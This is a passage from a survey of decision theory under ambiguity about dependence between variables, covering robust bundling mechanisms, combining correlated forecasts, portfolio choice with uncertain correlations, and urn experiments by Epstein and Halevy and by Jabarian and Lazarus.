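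Carroll sums up the intuition as advice not to bundle if you don't know how to, but points out that this is not a proof. A scheme's revenue could depend on how the values are related and still always exceed the revenue from separate sales, just as splitting a stake between two bets can be at least as good as a single bet whatever the dependence. The proof must therefore find a joint distribution under which no scheme earns more than separate sales. Carroll uses *virtual values*, which are buyers' actual values minus the cost to the seller of other buyers' incentives to imitate them. Under the distribution he constructs, the virtual value of any combination of goods is the sum of the virtual values of its parts, so the seller gains nothing by combining them.

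*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) extends this result to sellers who are also unsure about buyers' preferences within each dimension. For example, a seller may know how much buyers value each category of goods in total, but not how they value the individual goods. The seller then gets the best guarantee by selling each category as a bundle, separately from the others.

Their theorem requires payoffs that add up across dimensions, an agent who values money linearly, and a *worst-case type* in each dimension. A worst-case type exists if, for every value the seller has beliefs about, one possible preference is enough to represent all the incentives that limit the best separate scheme. In the example, this is the preference of a buyer who values all the goods in a category equally.

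Another of their examples shows that payments are essential. A principal makes two yes-or-no decisions, and there are two equally likely states. The principal wants a yes on the first decision in one state and a no in the other, and does not care about the second decision. An agent who knows the state always wants a yes on both. A yes on the first is worth 3 to the agent when the principal also wants it and 1 otherwise, while a yes on the second is always worth 2.

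If the principal treats the decisions separately, the agent's reports are useless, and the principal makes the right first decision only half the time. But if the agent must choose exactly one of the two decisions to get a yes, the agent picks the first exactly when the principal wants a yes there. The principal then always makes the right first decision, whatever the joint distribution. This works without money because the agent has to give up a yes on the second decision to get one on the first.

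### Forecasts with bounded dependence

Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures* (2022), study people who consider only limited departures from independence. Someone sees several forecasts and understands each one separately, but doesn't know how the information behind them is related. For forecasts of a single event, the person considers every joint distribution that satisfies

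1/b ≤ P(all signals | state) / product of P(each signal | state) ≤ b

for every state and every combination of signals. When b = 1, the signals are independent given the state. The logarithm of this ratio is called *pointwise mutual information*. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it does not require the signals to be numbers.

The *naive forecast* is the combined forecast under independence. If the event and its opposite are equally likely beforehand, its odds are the product of the odds in the separate forecasts. Levy and Razin prove that, for such an event, the possible combined forecasts are exactly those whose odds lie between the naive odds divided by b² and the naive odds multiplied by b². The bound is squared because dependence can make the signals rarer than expected in one state and more common than expected in the other.

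Suppose two analysts each think a risky investment will succeed with probability 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. The naive odds are 16 to 1, and the range of combined forecasts depends on b as follows:

| Bound b | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **1.5** | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| **2** | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| **3** | 0.64 | 0.99 |

An investor who follows the maxmin rule acts on the lowest probability. With b = 3, the investor acts on 0.80 after seeing one analyst's forecast, but acts on 0.64 and invests less after seeing a second, equally optimistic one. A third forecast of 0.8 would raise the figure to 0.88.

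Good news from a second analyst can discourage the investor because the investor takes the worst case after seeing the forecasts. The health agency instead chooses a rule before it sees any patients. It can always choose a rule that ignores a source, so adding a source can never lower its guarantee.

The range is also wide because the investor sees only the forecasts and knows nothing about how the analysts reached them. Suppose the investor knew that each analyst says "success" or "failure" and is right 80% of the time in either case. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, both would say "success" with probability at least 0.6 before a success and at most 0.2 before a failure. The odds of success after two "success" reports would then be at least 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, even with no bound on dependence. A bound of 3 can therefore leave the investor less certain than the full marginal class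 does when the investor knows the analysts' records.

#### Why caution can look like neglect

As the number of forecasts grows, the naive forecast can come so close to 0 or 1 that the bound hardly matters. If ten analysts each give a probability of 0.8, the naive odds are about a million to one. With b = 3, the lowest possible odds are still more than 100,000 to 1. An investor who allows for dependence will therefore invest almost the same amount as one who ignores it. In general, the range shrinks to the naive forecast if b² times the naive probability of being wrong approaches zero.

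Levy and Razin apply this to collateralised debt obligations. As an obligation includes more mortgages, its valuation depends more on the naive forecast, even if analysts try many scenarios for how defaults are related. The naive forecast may be badly wrong, since ten analysts who rely on the same report have no more information than one.

However, the result depends on how the bound changes with the number of forecasts. b has to be 2 to allow for the possibility that two forecasts of 0.8 justify no more confidence than one. For ten forecasts, it has to be 2⁹ = 512. Keeping b fixed as forecasts accumulate therefore rules out more and more of the dependence that the person first considered possible, which is hard to defend when the forecasts may share a source. An investor whose bound grew fast enough would not end up looking naive.

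Levy and Razin give several practical reasons why analysts put bounds on dependence. Models of large pools often assign the same dependence to many loans, some copula families allow only weak correlation, and historical data usually show moderate correlation. These reasons explain why analysts consider only modest dependence, but they are not evidence that the true dependence is modest. Before the 2008 crisis, the rating agency Moody's ran 1,250 scenarios for each loan in one of its models, and it later acknowledged that its stress scenarios had not been severe enough.

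### Ranges of correlation and concentrated portfolios

For asset returns, one can replace the set of joint distributions with a set of correlation matrices. Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation*, assume that an investor knows each asset's expected return and standard deviation and cares only about the mean and variance of the portfolio. The investor chooses the portfolio that maximises the minimum, over all the correlation matrices considered, of

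expected excess return − (γ/2) × variance,

where *excess return* is return above the riskless rate and γ measures risk aversion.

The result for two assets, which Jiang and colleagues credit also to Huang, Zhang and Zhu (2017), depends on their *Sharpe ratios*. An asset's Sharpe ratio is its expected excess return divided by its standard deviation. Suppose two assets have expected excess returns of 10% and 6% and standard deviations of 20%, so that their Sharpe ratios are 0.5 and 0.3. If γ = 5, the investor puts the following shares of wealth in each and keeps the rest in the riskless asset:

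| Correlations considered | First asset | Second asset |
|---|---|---|
| **Only 0.3** | 45% | 16% |
| **0.1 to 0.5** | 47% | 7% |
| **0 to 0.7** | 50% | None |
| **0.7 to 0.9** | 57% | −10% (a short position) |

A small holding of the second asset improves the portfolio if the correlation is below 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the ratio of the two Sharpe ratios, and a small short position improves it if the correlation is above 0.6. An investor who considers correlations on both sides of 0.6 worries that buying the asset would add too much risk and that shorting it would sacrifice return without reducing risk enough, so the investor does neither. Ellis's investor behaved in much the same way, not trading an asset over a range of prices.

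The same reasoning explains *inertia*, the investor's lack of response to changes in the assets' prospects. With correlations from 0 to 0.7, the investor would hold none of the second asset at any expected excess return from 0% to 7%. An investor who was sure of the correlation would adjust the portfolio after every change.

Jiang and colleagues prove similar results for any number of assets. If the ambiguity is large enough, the investor holds only the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio. With less ambiguity, the investor holds either a portfolio whose value does not depend on which correlations are correct or one that leaves out some assets.

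These results depend on both the maxmin rule and doubt about correlation. In the third row of the table, the worst-case correlation jumps from 0.7 to 0 as the investor moves from a small purchase to a small short sale. In the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the investor averages over the possible correlations, so the jump does not occur. Jiang and colleagues show that concentration and inertia of this kind disappear under the smooth model.

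They argue that their model can explain why many households hold few assets and rarely change their retirement portfolios, but transaction costs, the cost of information and doubt about expected returns can have similar effects. Doubt about expected returns is hard to rule out because those returns are difficult to estimate. With two years of data on an asset whose annual standard deviation is 20%, the standard error of its average annual return is about 14 percentage points, which is more than the expected excess return in the example. An investor with so little data would be unsure about the marginals as well as the dependence.

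### What the set has to contain

The full marginal class includes implausible joint distributions, such as one in which every buyer who values one good highly also values the other highly. This is one objection to using the full class, but the case for a simple policy does not need all of it. Suppose a policy gives the same expected payoff under every joint distribution in the class. It then gives the best guarantee over any subset that contains a distribution for which the policy would be optimal even if that distribution were known.

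In the examples above, such a distribution need not be extreme. If the two symptoms are independent given the disease, the agency would treat 5% of Covid patients and 5% of flu patients because of the fever data but not because of the cough data. If the figures were 4% and 6%, the gains and losses from treating these patients would cancel out, and no rule would do better than relying on coughs alone. The correlations between the symptoms would then be only about 0.07 in size. An agency that considers this much dependence possible cannot guarantee a better result than it would get by relying on coughs alone.

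The shop's set has to allow more dependence, but far less than perfect dependence. Suppose the correlation between buyers' values is 1/3. One-third of buyers then value both goods at $2, one-third value both at $1, and the rest value exactly one at $2. A bundle at $3 sells to two-thirds of buyers and brings in $2 per buyer on average, the same as separate sales. No other scheme earns more. To get another dollar from each buyer who values only one good at $2, the shop has to sell them more of the other good. Buyers who value both at $2 can then choose the same deal, so the shop loses a dollar on each of them. The two groups are the same size, so the loss cancels the gain. Separate sales therefore give the best guarantee for any set that includes a correlation of 1/3.

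The investor drops the second asset if the range of correlations includes 0.6. Jiang and colleagues suggest using a confidence interval, which ties the range to data. Suppose the estimated correlation is 0.3. With five years of monthly returns, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.51, so the investor holds both assets. With two years, it runs from about −0.12 to 0.63, so the investor drops the second asset. But with a 90% interval for the same two years, the upper end falls to about 0.58, and the investor puts about 1% of wealth in the second asset. Neither the data nor the axioms determine which confidence level to use.

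The bound in Levy and Razin's model raises the same problem. They suggest inferring it by comparing the investment choices of people with the same attitude to ambiguity, since those with a lower bound invest more. This comparison would show which bound people use, but not whether it is reasonable.

Knowing how some of the sources are related is a better reason to reduce the set. A doctor may understand how X-rays and MRI scans are related but not how either relates to a new genetic test. De Oliveira and colleagues show that the doctor can then treat the X-ray and the scan as a single source and apply the same theory. This does not work when the groups of sources with known relationships overlap, as when a person knows how the first source relates to the second and the second to the third, but not how the first relates to the third.

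Knowing only why the sources are related may not reduce the set at all. Suppose several financial advisers work from the same data, and this is the only reason their advice is related. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that this does not rule out any joint distribution. The shared data could already contain everything the advisers say, with each adviser passing on one part, and this can produce any dependence the marginals allow. Reducing the set would require knowing something about what the data contain or how the advisers use them.

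## What experiments show about ambiguity over dependence

Most of the laboratory evidence on dependence ambiguity comes from Epstein and Halevy, who tested their two-urn bets on students at the University of British Columbia in 2013, 2014 and 2015. They published the study in 2019, and the February 2017 version gives the detailed results. Between 19% and 41% of subjects, depending on the experiment, showed One over Two, the preference for one-urn bets that no single probability distribution can explain. It is less clear how many of them were reacting to dependence ambiguity rather than to something else about two-urn bets.

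### How to tell a strict preference from a tie

A subject who picks R1 over Same may simply be indifferent. To check, in 2015 Epstein and Halevy asked each question in three versions. In one version both bets paid $25, and in the other two a different bet was raised to $26. Someone who chooses R1 for $25 over Same for $26 gives up a dollar of prize money, so they must strictly prefer R1 when the prizes are equal. A risk-neutral subject who values R1 like a 50% chance of winning would make that choice only if they valued Same like a chance below about 48%.

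In four questions, subjects compared R1 and B1 with Same and Different. Two more questions repeated Ellsberg's comparison, using a third urn with one red and one black ball. Epstein and Halevy classified a subject as One over Two if one of the two relevant preferences was strict and the other was at least weak, which is still enough to rule out a single distribution.

A separate group of subjects filled in choice lists, each with 20 choices between a bet and sure amounts from $0 to $25. The amount at which a subject switched from the bet to the money approximates the bet's value. Epstein and Halevy counted a preference between two bets as strict only if the switching points were at least two lines apart, because an indifferent subject might break a tie differently in two lists.

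Only one question counted for payment. Each subject received that question's number in a sealed envelope before making any choices and opened the envelope after the draws. This order was meant to discourage subjects from hedging one answer with another. Subjects also chose which urn to use for their one-urn bets, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had rigged it.

Of the 153 subjects who made pairwise choices, Epstein and Halevy excluded 19 for inconsistent answers within a set of three versions, such as taking the smaller prize both times, and five for intransitive choices across sets. They excluded three of the 77 subjects who used choice lists.

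### What the subjects chose

| | Pairwise choices | Choice lists |
|---|---|---|
| **One over Two** | 25 (19%) | 25 (34%) |
| **Two over One** | 10 (8%) | 18 (24%) |
| **Weak preference for one-urn bets** | 30 (23%) | 5 (7%) |
| **Weak preference for two-urn bets** | 15 (12%) | 1 (1%) |
| **No preference either way** | 15 (12%) | 17 (23%) |
| **Fits one distribution with dependence** | 34 (26%) | 8 (11%) |
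| **Total** | 129 | 74 |

In the pairwise choices, subjects with a weak preference always took the larger prize when the prizes differed. They may have been indifferent or had a preference worth less than a dollar to them. Anywhere from 35 to 80 of these 129 subjects could therefore have preferences that no single distribution fits.

In the pairwise choices, only 27% of subjects behaved in a way that no single distribution can explain, compared with 58% in the lists. One over Two was much more common than its reverse in the pairwise choices, but in the lists the split was 25 to 18, which could easily arise by chance if the two patterns were equally common. Epstein and Halevy suggest that pairwise choices may be more demanding, and that a list requires subjects to combine beliefs and prizes into a sum of money.

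The lists may also favour violations mechanically. A subject might give R1 and B1 the same value, and Same and Different the same value, simply because each pair looks symmetric. If these two values are at least two lines apart, no single distribution fits the subject's choices, even if the difference was a careless error.

The 34 subjects in the last row of the pairwise column rank the one-urn bets between Same and Different, which fits a belief that the colours tend to match or a belief that they tend to differ. In the two earlier experiments, subjects leaned towards believing that the colours tend to differ. When they chose directly between Same and Different, 33 of 111 strictly preferred Different and seven strictly preferred Same. Epstein and Halevy suggest that some may feel "there are only so many red balls to go around".

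These subjects may still perceive ambiguity about dependence. Suppose someone is sure that each urn is half red and thinks the probability that the colours match is between 0.1 and 0.4. Under the maxmin rule, Different is worth 0.6, R1 is worth 0.5 and Same is worth 0.1. An observer who saw only the ranking would attribute it to a single distribution with negative dependence.

### The overlap with Ellsberg's pattern

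If One over Two came from a general dislike of ambiguity, it should be more common among subjects who strictly preferred the known urn in Ellsberg's comparison. It was not. Epstein and Halevy's totals imply the following split:

| | Ellsberg-averse, pairwise | Others, pairwise | Ellsberg-averse, lists | Others, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One over Two** | 12 of 60 | 13 of 69 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 44 |
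| **Two over One** | 8 of 60 | 2 of 69 | 13 of 30 | 5 of 44 |

Ellsberg-averse subjects were instead more likely to show Two over One. This makes sense if the comparison is relative, because a person who dislikes not knowing what is in an urn has a reason to avoid R1 and B1. Errors in the lists could produce some of this association, since a subject who accidentally undervalues R1 and B1 looks both Ellsberg-averse and inclined towards Two over One. The pairwise choices are less prone to this problem because subjects made each comparison separately.

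With the lists, 28 of the 43 subjects who showed either pattern also preferred or avoided the unknown urn for both colours in Ellsberg's comparison, which is inconsistent with a single distribution. (The paper gives 25 in its text and 28 in its table, but only 28 fits the reported p-value of 0.034.) With pairwise choices, the figure was 20 of 35, and the association was not significant.

The 12 and nine subjects who combined Ellsberg's pattern with One over Two matter most for choosing between models because, as an earlier section showed, a person who is certain that the urns have the same composition cannot make this combination of choices.

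### The earlier experiments and their controls

The 2013 experiment used urns of ten balls and prizes of $100 or $101. The 2014 experiment used urns of two balls and prizes of $50 or $51. A preference for One over Two was more common in both than in the 2015 pairwise choices. In 2013, 23 of 56 subjects showed this preference and four showed the reverse. In 2014, 18 of 55 showed it and six showed the reverse. The extra dollar was 1% of the prize in 2013 but 4% in 2015, so the 2013 experiment could detect a weaker preference.

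Another difference between the designs is that each subject in 2013 and 2014 bet on only one colour, so someone who thought the urn was mostly red could bet on red and appear to show One over Two. Epstein and Halevy therefore excluded subjects who rejected the symmetry between colours in 2013 and those who strictly preferred one colour in 2014. With much looser exclusions, the share showing One over Two was 40% in 2013 and 38% in 2014.

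Two control treatments in 2014 tested other explanations. The first tested whether the simplicity of one-urn bets could explain subjects' choices. Both urns were known to hold one red and one black ball, so every bet had a 50% chance of winning. Of the 43 subjects, 20 (47%) had a strict preference in at least one comparison between a one-urn and a two-urn bet, compared with 50 of 78 (64%) when the urns' contents were unknown. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but strict preferences were still almost three-quarters as common without ambiguity as with it.

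In the second control, both balls came from the same unknown urn, with the first returned before the second draw, so the urn's composition was the same for both draws. Eight of 37 subjects strictly preferred the one-ball bet to Same, compared with 34 of 75 when there were two urns. Epstein and Halevy take this as evidence that the unknown relation between the urns makes one-urn bets more attractive.

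But Same is also a better bet in this control. If the urn is equally likely to contain zero, one or two red balls, the colours match with probability 5/6. A person with this single belief would strictly prefer Same to a one-ball bet, but would be indifferent if there were two independently filled urns. Some of the fall from 45% to 22% may therefore be due to better odds rather than the removal of ambiguity.

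Epstein and Halevy tried a second way to detect dependence ambiguity in 2013. Subjects first stated an amount x that made a bet paying $x if the colours differed about as good as a bet paying $100 if urn 1 yielded red and urn 2 black. The experimenters then added a payment of $x to both bets if the colours matched. The first bet now paid $x for certain, and by the sure-thing principle subjects should not strictly prefer it to the second.

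Of 49 subjects, 28 chose the certain amount. Twelve of these 28 made choices between one-urn and two-urn bets that no single probability distribution can explain, as did 12 of the other 21. Choosing the certain amount was therefore not linked to these violations, and it was not linked to choices in Ellsberg's comparison either. Epstein and Halevy concluded that subjects chose the certain amount mainly because they were attracted to certainty, as people also are when all the probabilities are known.

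#### Could the payment method explain the choices?

A subject who treats the whole session as one decision can hedge across questions. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022, *Randomize at your own Risk*) compared subjects who made a single choice with others who made several and were paid for one of them, chosen at random. According to Halevy's summary, about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single problem, which can make them look neutral towards ambiguity.

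In Epstein and Halevy's experiments, choosing Same in one question and Different in another would be such a hedge, and would look like Two over One. Only 15 of the 240 subjects who made pairwise choices were Ellsberg-averse and showed that pattern. Choosing R1 and B1 would also be a hedge, but subjects could do this only in 2015. That year, 12 of 129 subjects combined Ellsberg aversion with One over Two, compared with 28 of 111 in the two earlier experiments. Hedging is therefore unlikely to explain most cases of One over Two.

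### Neglecting dependence

People can mishandle dependence without having any doubts about it. *Correlation neglect* means treating related variables as if they were independent, for example by counting two news reports as separate evidence when both rely on the same witness. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied this error when people form beliefs, and Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) studied it when people invest, in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*.

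Eyster and Weizsäcker gave subjects pairs of investment problems. Both problems in a pair had the same attainable returns, but the correlations between the assets differed. Expected utility theory predicts the same choice of returns in both, but subjects behaved very differently. Some of this behaviour fitted correlation neglect, and some fitted the *1/n heuristic*, which here means putting half the money in each of two assets.

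An example shows how both habits distort a portfolio. Suppose shares A and B are independent and equally good, and an investor who wants to minimise risk splits the money equally between them. Now replace B with a fund that holds half A and half B. If short positions are allowed, the same returns are still available, and the investor should put everything in the fund. Someone who thinks A and the fund are independent would put a third of the money directly in A and end up with two-thirds in A overall. Someone who follows the 1/n heuristic would end up with three-quarters in A.

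Correlation neglect does not explain One over Two, because in the earlier examples certainty that the draws were independent led to indifference or to Two over One. Neglect could therefore explain why some subjects had no preference or preferred two-urn bets. Epstein and Halevy point out that neither Enke and Zimmermann nor Eyster and Weizsäcker designed their experiments to test whether a single distribution fits the choices.

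Some people also respond to dependence when all probabilities are known. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports experiments on whether a choice between lotteries depends on how their outcomes are correlated. A minority of subjects produced the overall effect, which was the opposite of what theories based on regret or on the salience of large differences predict. Sensitivity to dependence therefore does not by itself show that people are responding to ambiguity.

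### Avoiding a bet that cannot be worse

People may dislike urns of unknown composition even when not knowing the composition cannot lower their chance of winning. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2023) tested this with bets on two balls from the same urn. The player draws a ball, returns it, draws again and wins $3 if the colours match. With 50 red and 50 blue balls, the chance of winning is 50%. With any other mixture it is higher, as it was for bets on Same when both urns had the same composition.

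Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people online, representative of the United States in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed their checks for attention and consistency. Each person stated the value of the main bets twice, using lists of sure amounts from $0 to $3. The averages were:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| **One ball, known urn** | 50% | $1.18 |
| **Two balls, known urn** | 50% | $1.10 |
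| **Two balls, unknown urn** | At least 50% | $1.01 |

The paper's headline figure is that 55% of subjects preferred a known bet to an ambiguous one that could not be worse than the known bet. This figure compares the first row with the last, so the bets differ in the number of balls as well as in ambiguity. In the cleaner comparison, with two balls in both bets, 45% valued the known urn more highly. Even a difference of a few cents counts towards these shares, but the average gap of 9 cents between the two-ball bets is too large to be due to chance.

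#### Did the subjects understand the bets?

Jabarian and Lazarus asked 179 subjects to value two-ball bets on urns that held 40 to 60, 60 to 100 or 95 to 100 red balls out of 100. As they should, 147 subjects valued the more uneven urns at least as highly as the more even ones. This group still undervalued the original ambiguous bet as much as everyone else did, so the examples do not seem to have changed their minds. But half the group saw the examples only after valuing the original bet, which weakens the comparison.

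Other answers suggest that many subjects had a poor grasp of the odds. A group of 192 put a value of 98 cents on a bet that three balls from the known urn would all match, although that bet wins a quarter of the time and pays 75 cents on average.

People also undervalue such bets when there is no ambiguity. For another 158 subjects, a random device chose the urn's composition, with every number of red balls from 0 to 100 equally likely. Two balls from this urn match with probability 0.67. Yet subjects valued this bet less than the one-ball 50% bet. The gap was slightly smaller than for the ambiguous two-ball bet, but not significantly so. Difficulty with bets that resolve in stages could therefore explain much of the result.

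Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that it may be hard to separate aversion to ambiguity from aversion to complexity. They find correlations of about 0.9 or more between the aversions, after correcting for measurement error. These figures overstate the connection, because each aversion is measured as the value of the same one-ball bet minus the value of another bet. If all the underlying values were equally variable and uncorrelated, the shared term alone would produce a correlation of 0.5.

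In a related experiment, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*) had subjects choose between a bet with a known 49% chance of winning and a bet on either colour from an urn with unknown contents. Subjects first saw two draws from the unknown urn. If they plan to bet on the colour of the first draw, they win when the ball drawn for the bet matches it. The chance of a match is again at least 50% whatever the urn contains, so this plan beats the known bet. According to Jabarian and Lazarus, 48.1% still chose the known bet after certain draws, but the share fell after subjects watched explanatory videos.

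Chun-Lei Yang and Lan Yao designed an experiment in which an uneven urn did not raise the average payment. As Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) describe it in an earlier version of their paper, a player won 50 yuan if the first of two balls was red and another 50 if the second was white. The average payment is 50 yuan for every composition, but the risk is greatest when the urn is half red. A risk-averse player should therefore prefer the unknown urn, yet as many as 45% of risk-averse subjects made choices that violated monotonicity.

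#### Two draws from one urn or from two

The Two-Ball result may partly reflect dependence ambiguity. Subjects valued a bet on two independently filled unknown urns about as much as the bet on two draws from one unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus therefore could not rule out that subjects thought of the single urn as two. They argue that this mistake would not explain the result, because the chance of a match would still be at least 50%.

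That argument assumes that players average over a single procedure that fills both urns. Under the maxmin rule, a player who mistakenly thinks the urns could lean towards different colours would value the bet below 0.5, as in the earlier examples with independent draws, even though the chance of winning cannot be below 50%.

### Known marginals and an unknown link

Under the maxmin rule, one known marginal is enough to separate ambiguity about dependence from ambiguity about the marginals. Jabarian and Lazarus's experiment comes close to this design. The remaining 179 subjects valued bets that a ball from the known urn would match one from the unknown urn. If the draws are independent, the chance of a match is 50%, whatever the unknown urn contains.

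Subjects valued these bets significantly less than bets on two balls from the known urn. Under the maxmin rule, this would mean that they thought the colours might tend to differ. But they had little reason to suspect a link between separate urns, so they may just have disliked having an unknown urn in the bet. To detect dependence ambiguity this way, an experimenter would need to compare a bet with an unknown link to one with draws that subjects understand to be independent, while keeping the same unknown urn in both.

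Disclosing both marginals, as in the design with numbered balls, would avoid this problem, but no published experiment seems to do so while leaving the link unknown. New urn experiments still vary what people know about a single urn. The tasks in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), for example, range from urns with a known number of balls of each colour to urns for which even the total is unknown, but none varies how two urns are related.

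### Do choices require multiple priors at all?

Bets on urns involve only a few choices per person. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 154 people who each made 50 investment decisions in an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues. In each decision, a subject divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Because the only unknown was how the 2/3 was split between those two states, the data can't test ambiguity about dependence, but they do show how often a model needs more than one prior.

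Hardly anyone fits any model perfectly, so Dembo and colleagues calculated how far each subject's budgets would have to shrink before the choices no longer contradicted the model. A score of 0.9 means that inconsistent choices wasted up to 10% of the budget. The models with a single prior assume that the three states are equally likely:

| Model | Share of subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| **Expected utility** | 28.6% |
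| **α-maxmin** | 39.6% |
| **Probabilistic sophistication** | 44.8% |
| **The better of the last two for each subject** | 50.0% |
| **Broadest class compatible with multiple priors** | 68.2% |

The last class requires little more than treating the two uncertain states symmetrically and respecting the known probabilities, so 68.2% is an upper limit on what the models in it can explain. Among specific models, neither those with one prior nor those with several clearly fit better. The α-maxmin rule scored better for 42.9% of subjects and probabilistic sophistication for 44.8%. Many people who depart from expected utility may therefore have a single prior and an unusual attitude to risk. In this experiment, the α-maxmin rule reduces to expected utility when α is 0.5. The best-fitting values were mostly just above that, so ambiguity aversion was mild on average.

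Dembo and colleagues also compared these subjects with 168 others who knew that all three states were equally likely. The two groups were about equally consistent with expected utility, which suggests that many violations are unrelated to ambiguity. But there was more for multiple priors to explain when probabilities were unknown, because the known-probability group showed only a modest gap between probabilistic sophistication and expected utility.

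Even where several priors are needed, the maxmin rule may be the wrong way to use them. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) tested this with a coin toss between bets on two independent sources of ambiguity. Suppose the chance of winning each bet is either 0.4 or 0.6. The worst case for the coin toss is still 0.4, so a maxmin player gains nothing from it. In the smooth model, a player who thinks the two chances are independent and equally likely to be high or low puts 50% probability on the coin toss having a winning chance of 0.5. An ambiguity-averse player prefers this smaller spread. Among subjects who were sensitive to ambiguity, Cubitt and colleagues found more support for the smooth model's prediction than for α-maxmin's.

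Some people may not have a complete ranking of their options. *Difficult Decisions*, by Halevy, David Walker-Jones and Lanny Zrill, uses a procedure that can reveal when people cannot rank options. Choices that conflicted with expected utility often also conflicted with flexible models of complete preferences. Subjects sometimes randomised deliberately because they were indifferent, wanted a hedge or could not rank the alternatives. Two-urn bets could easily be hard to rank, and a subject forced to pick one might choose R1 without valuing it more than Same. Ellis's version of the theory that does not assume completeness would describe that subject better than the maxmin rule does.
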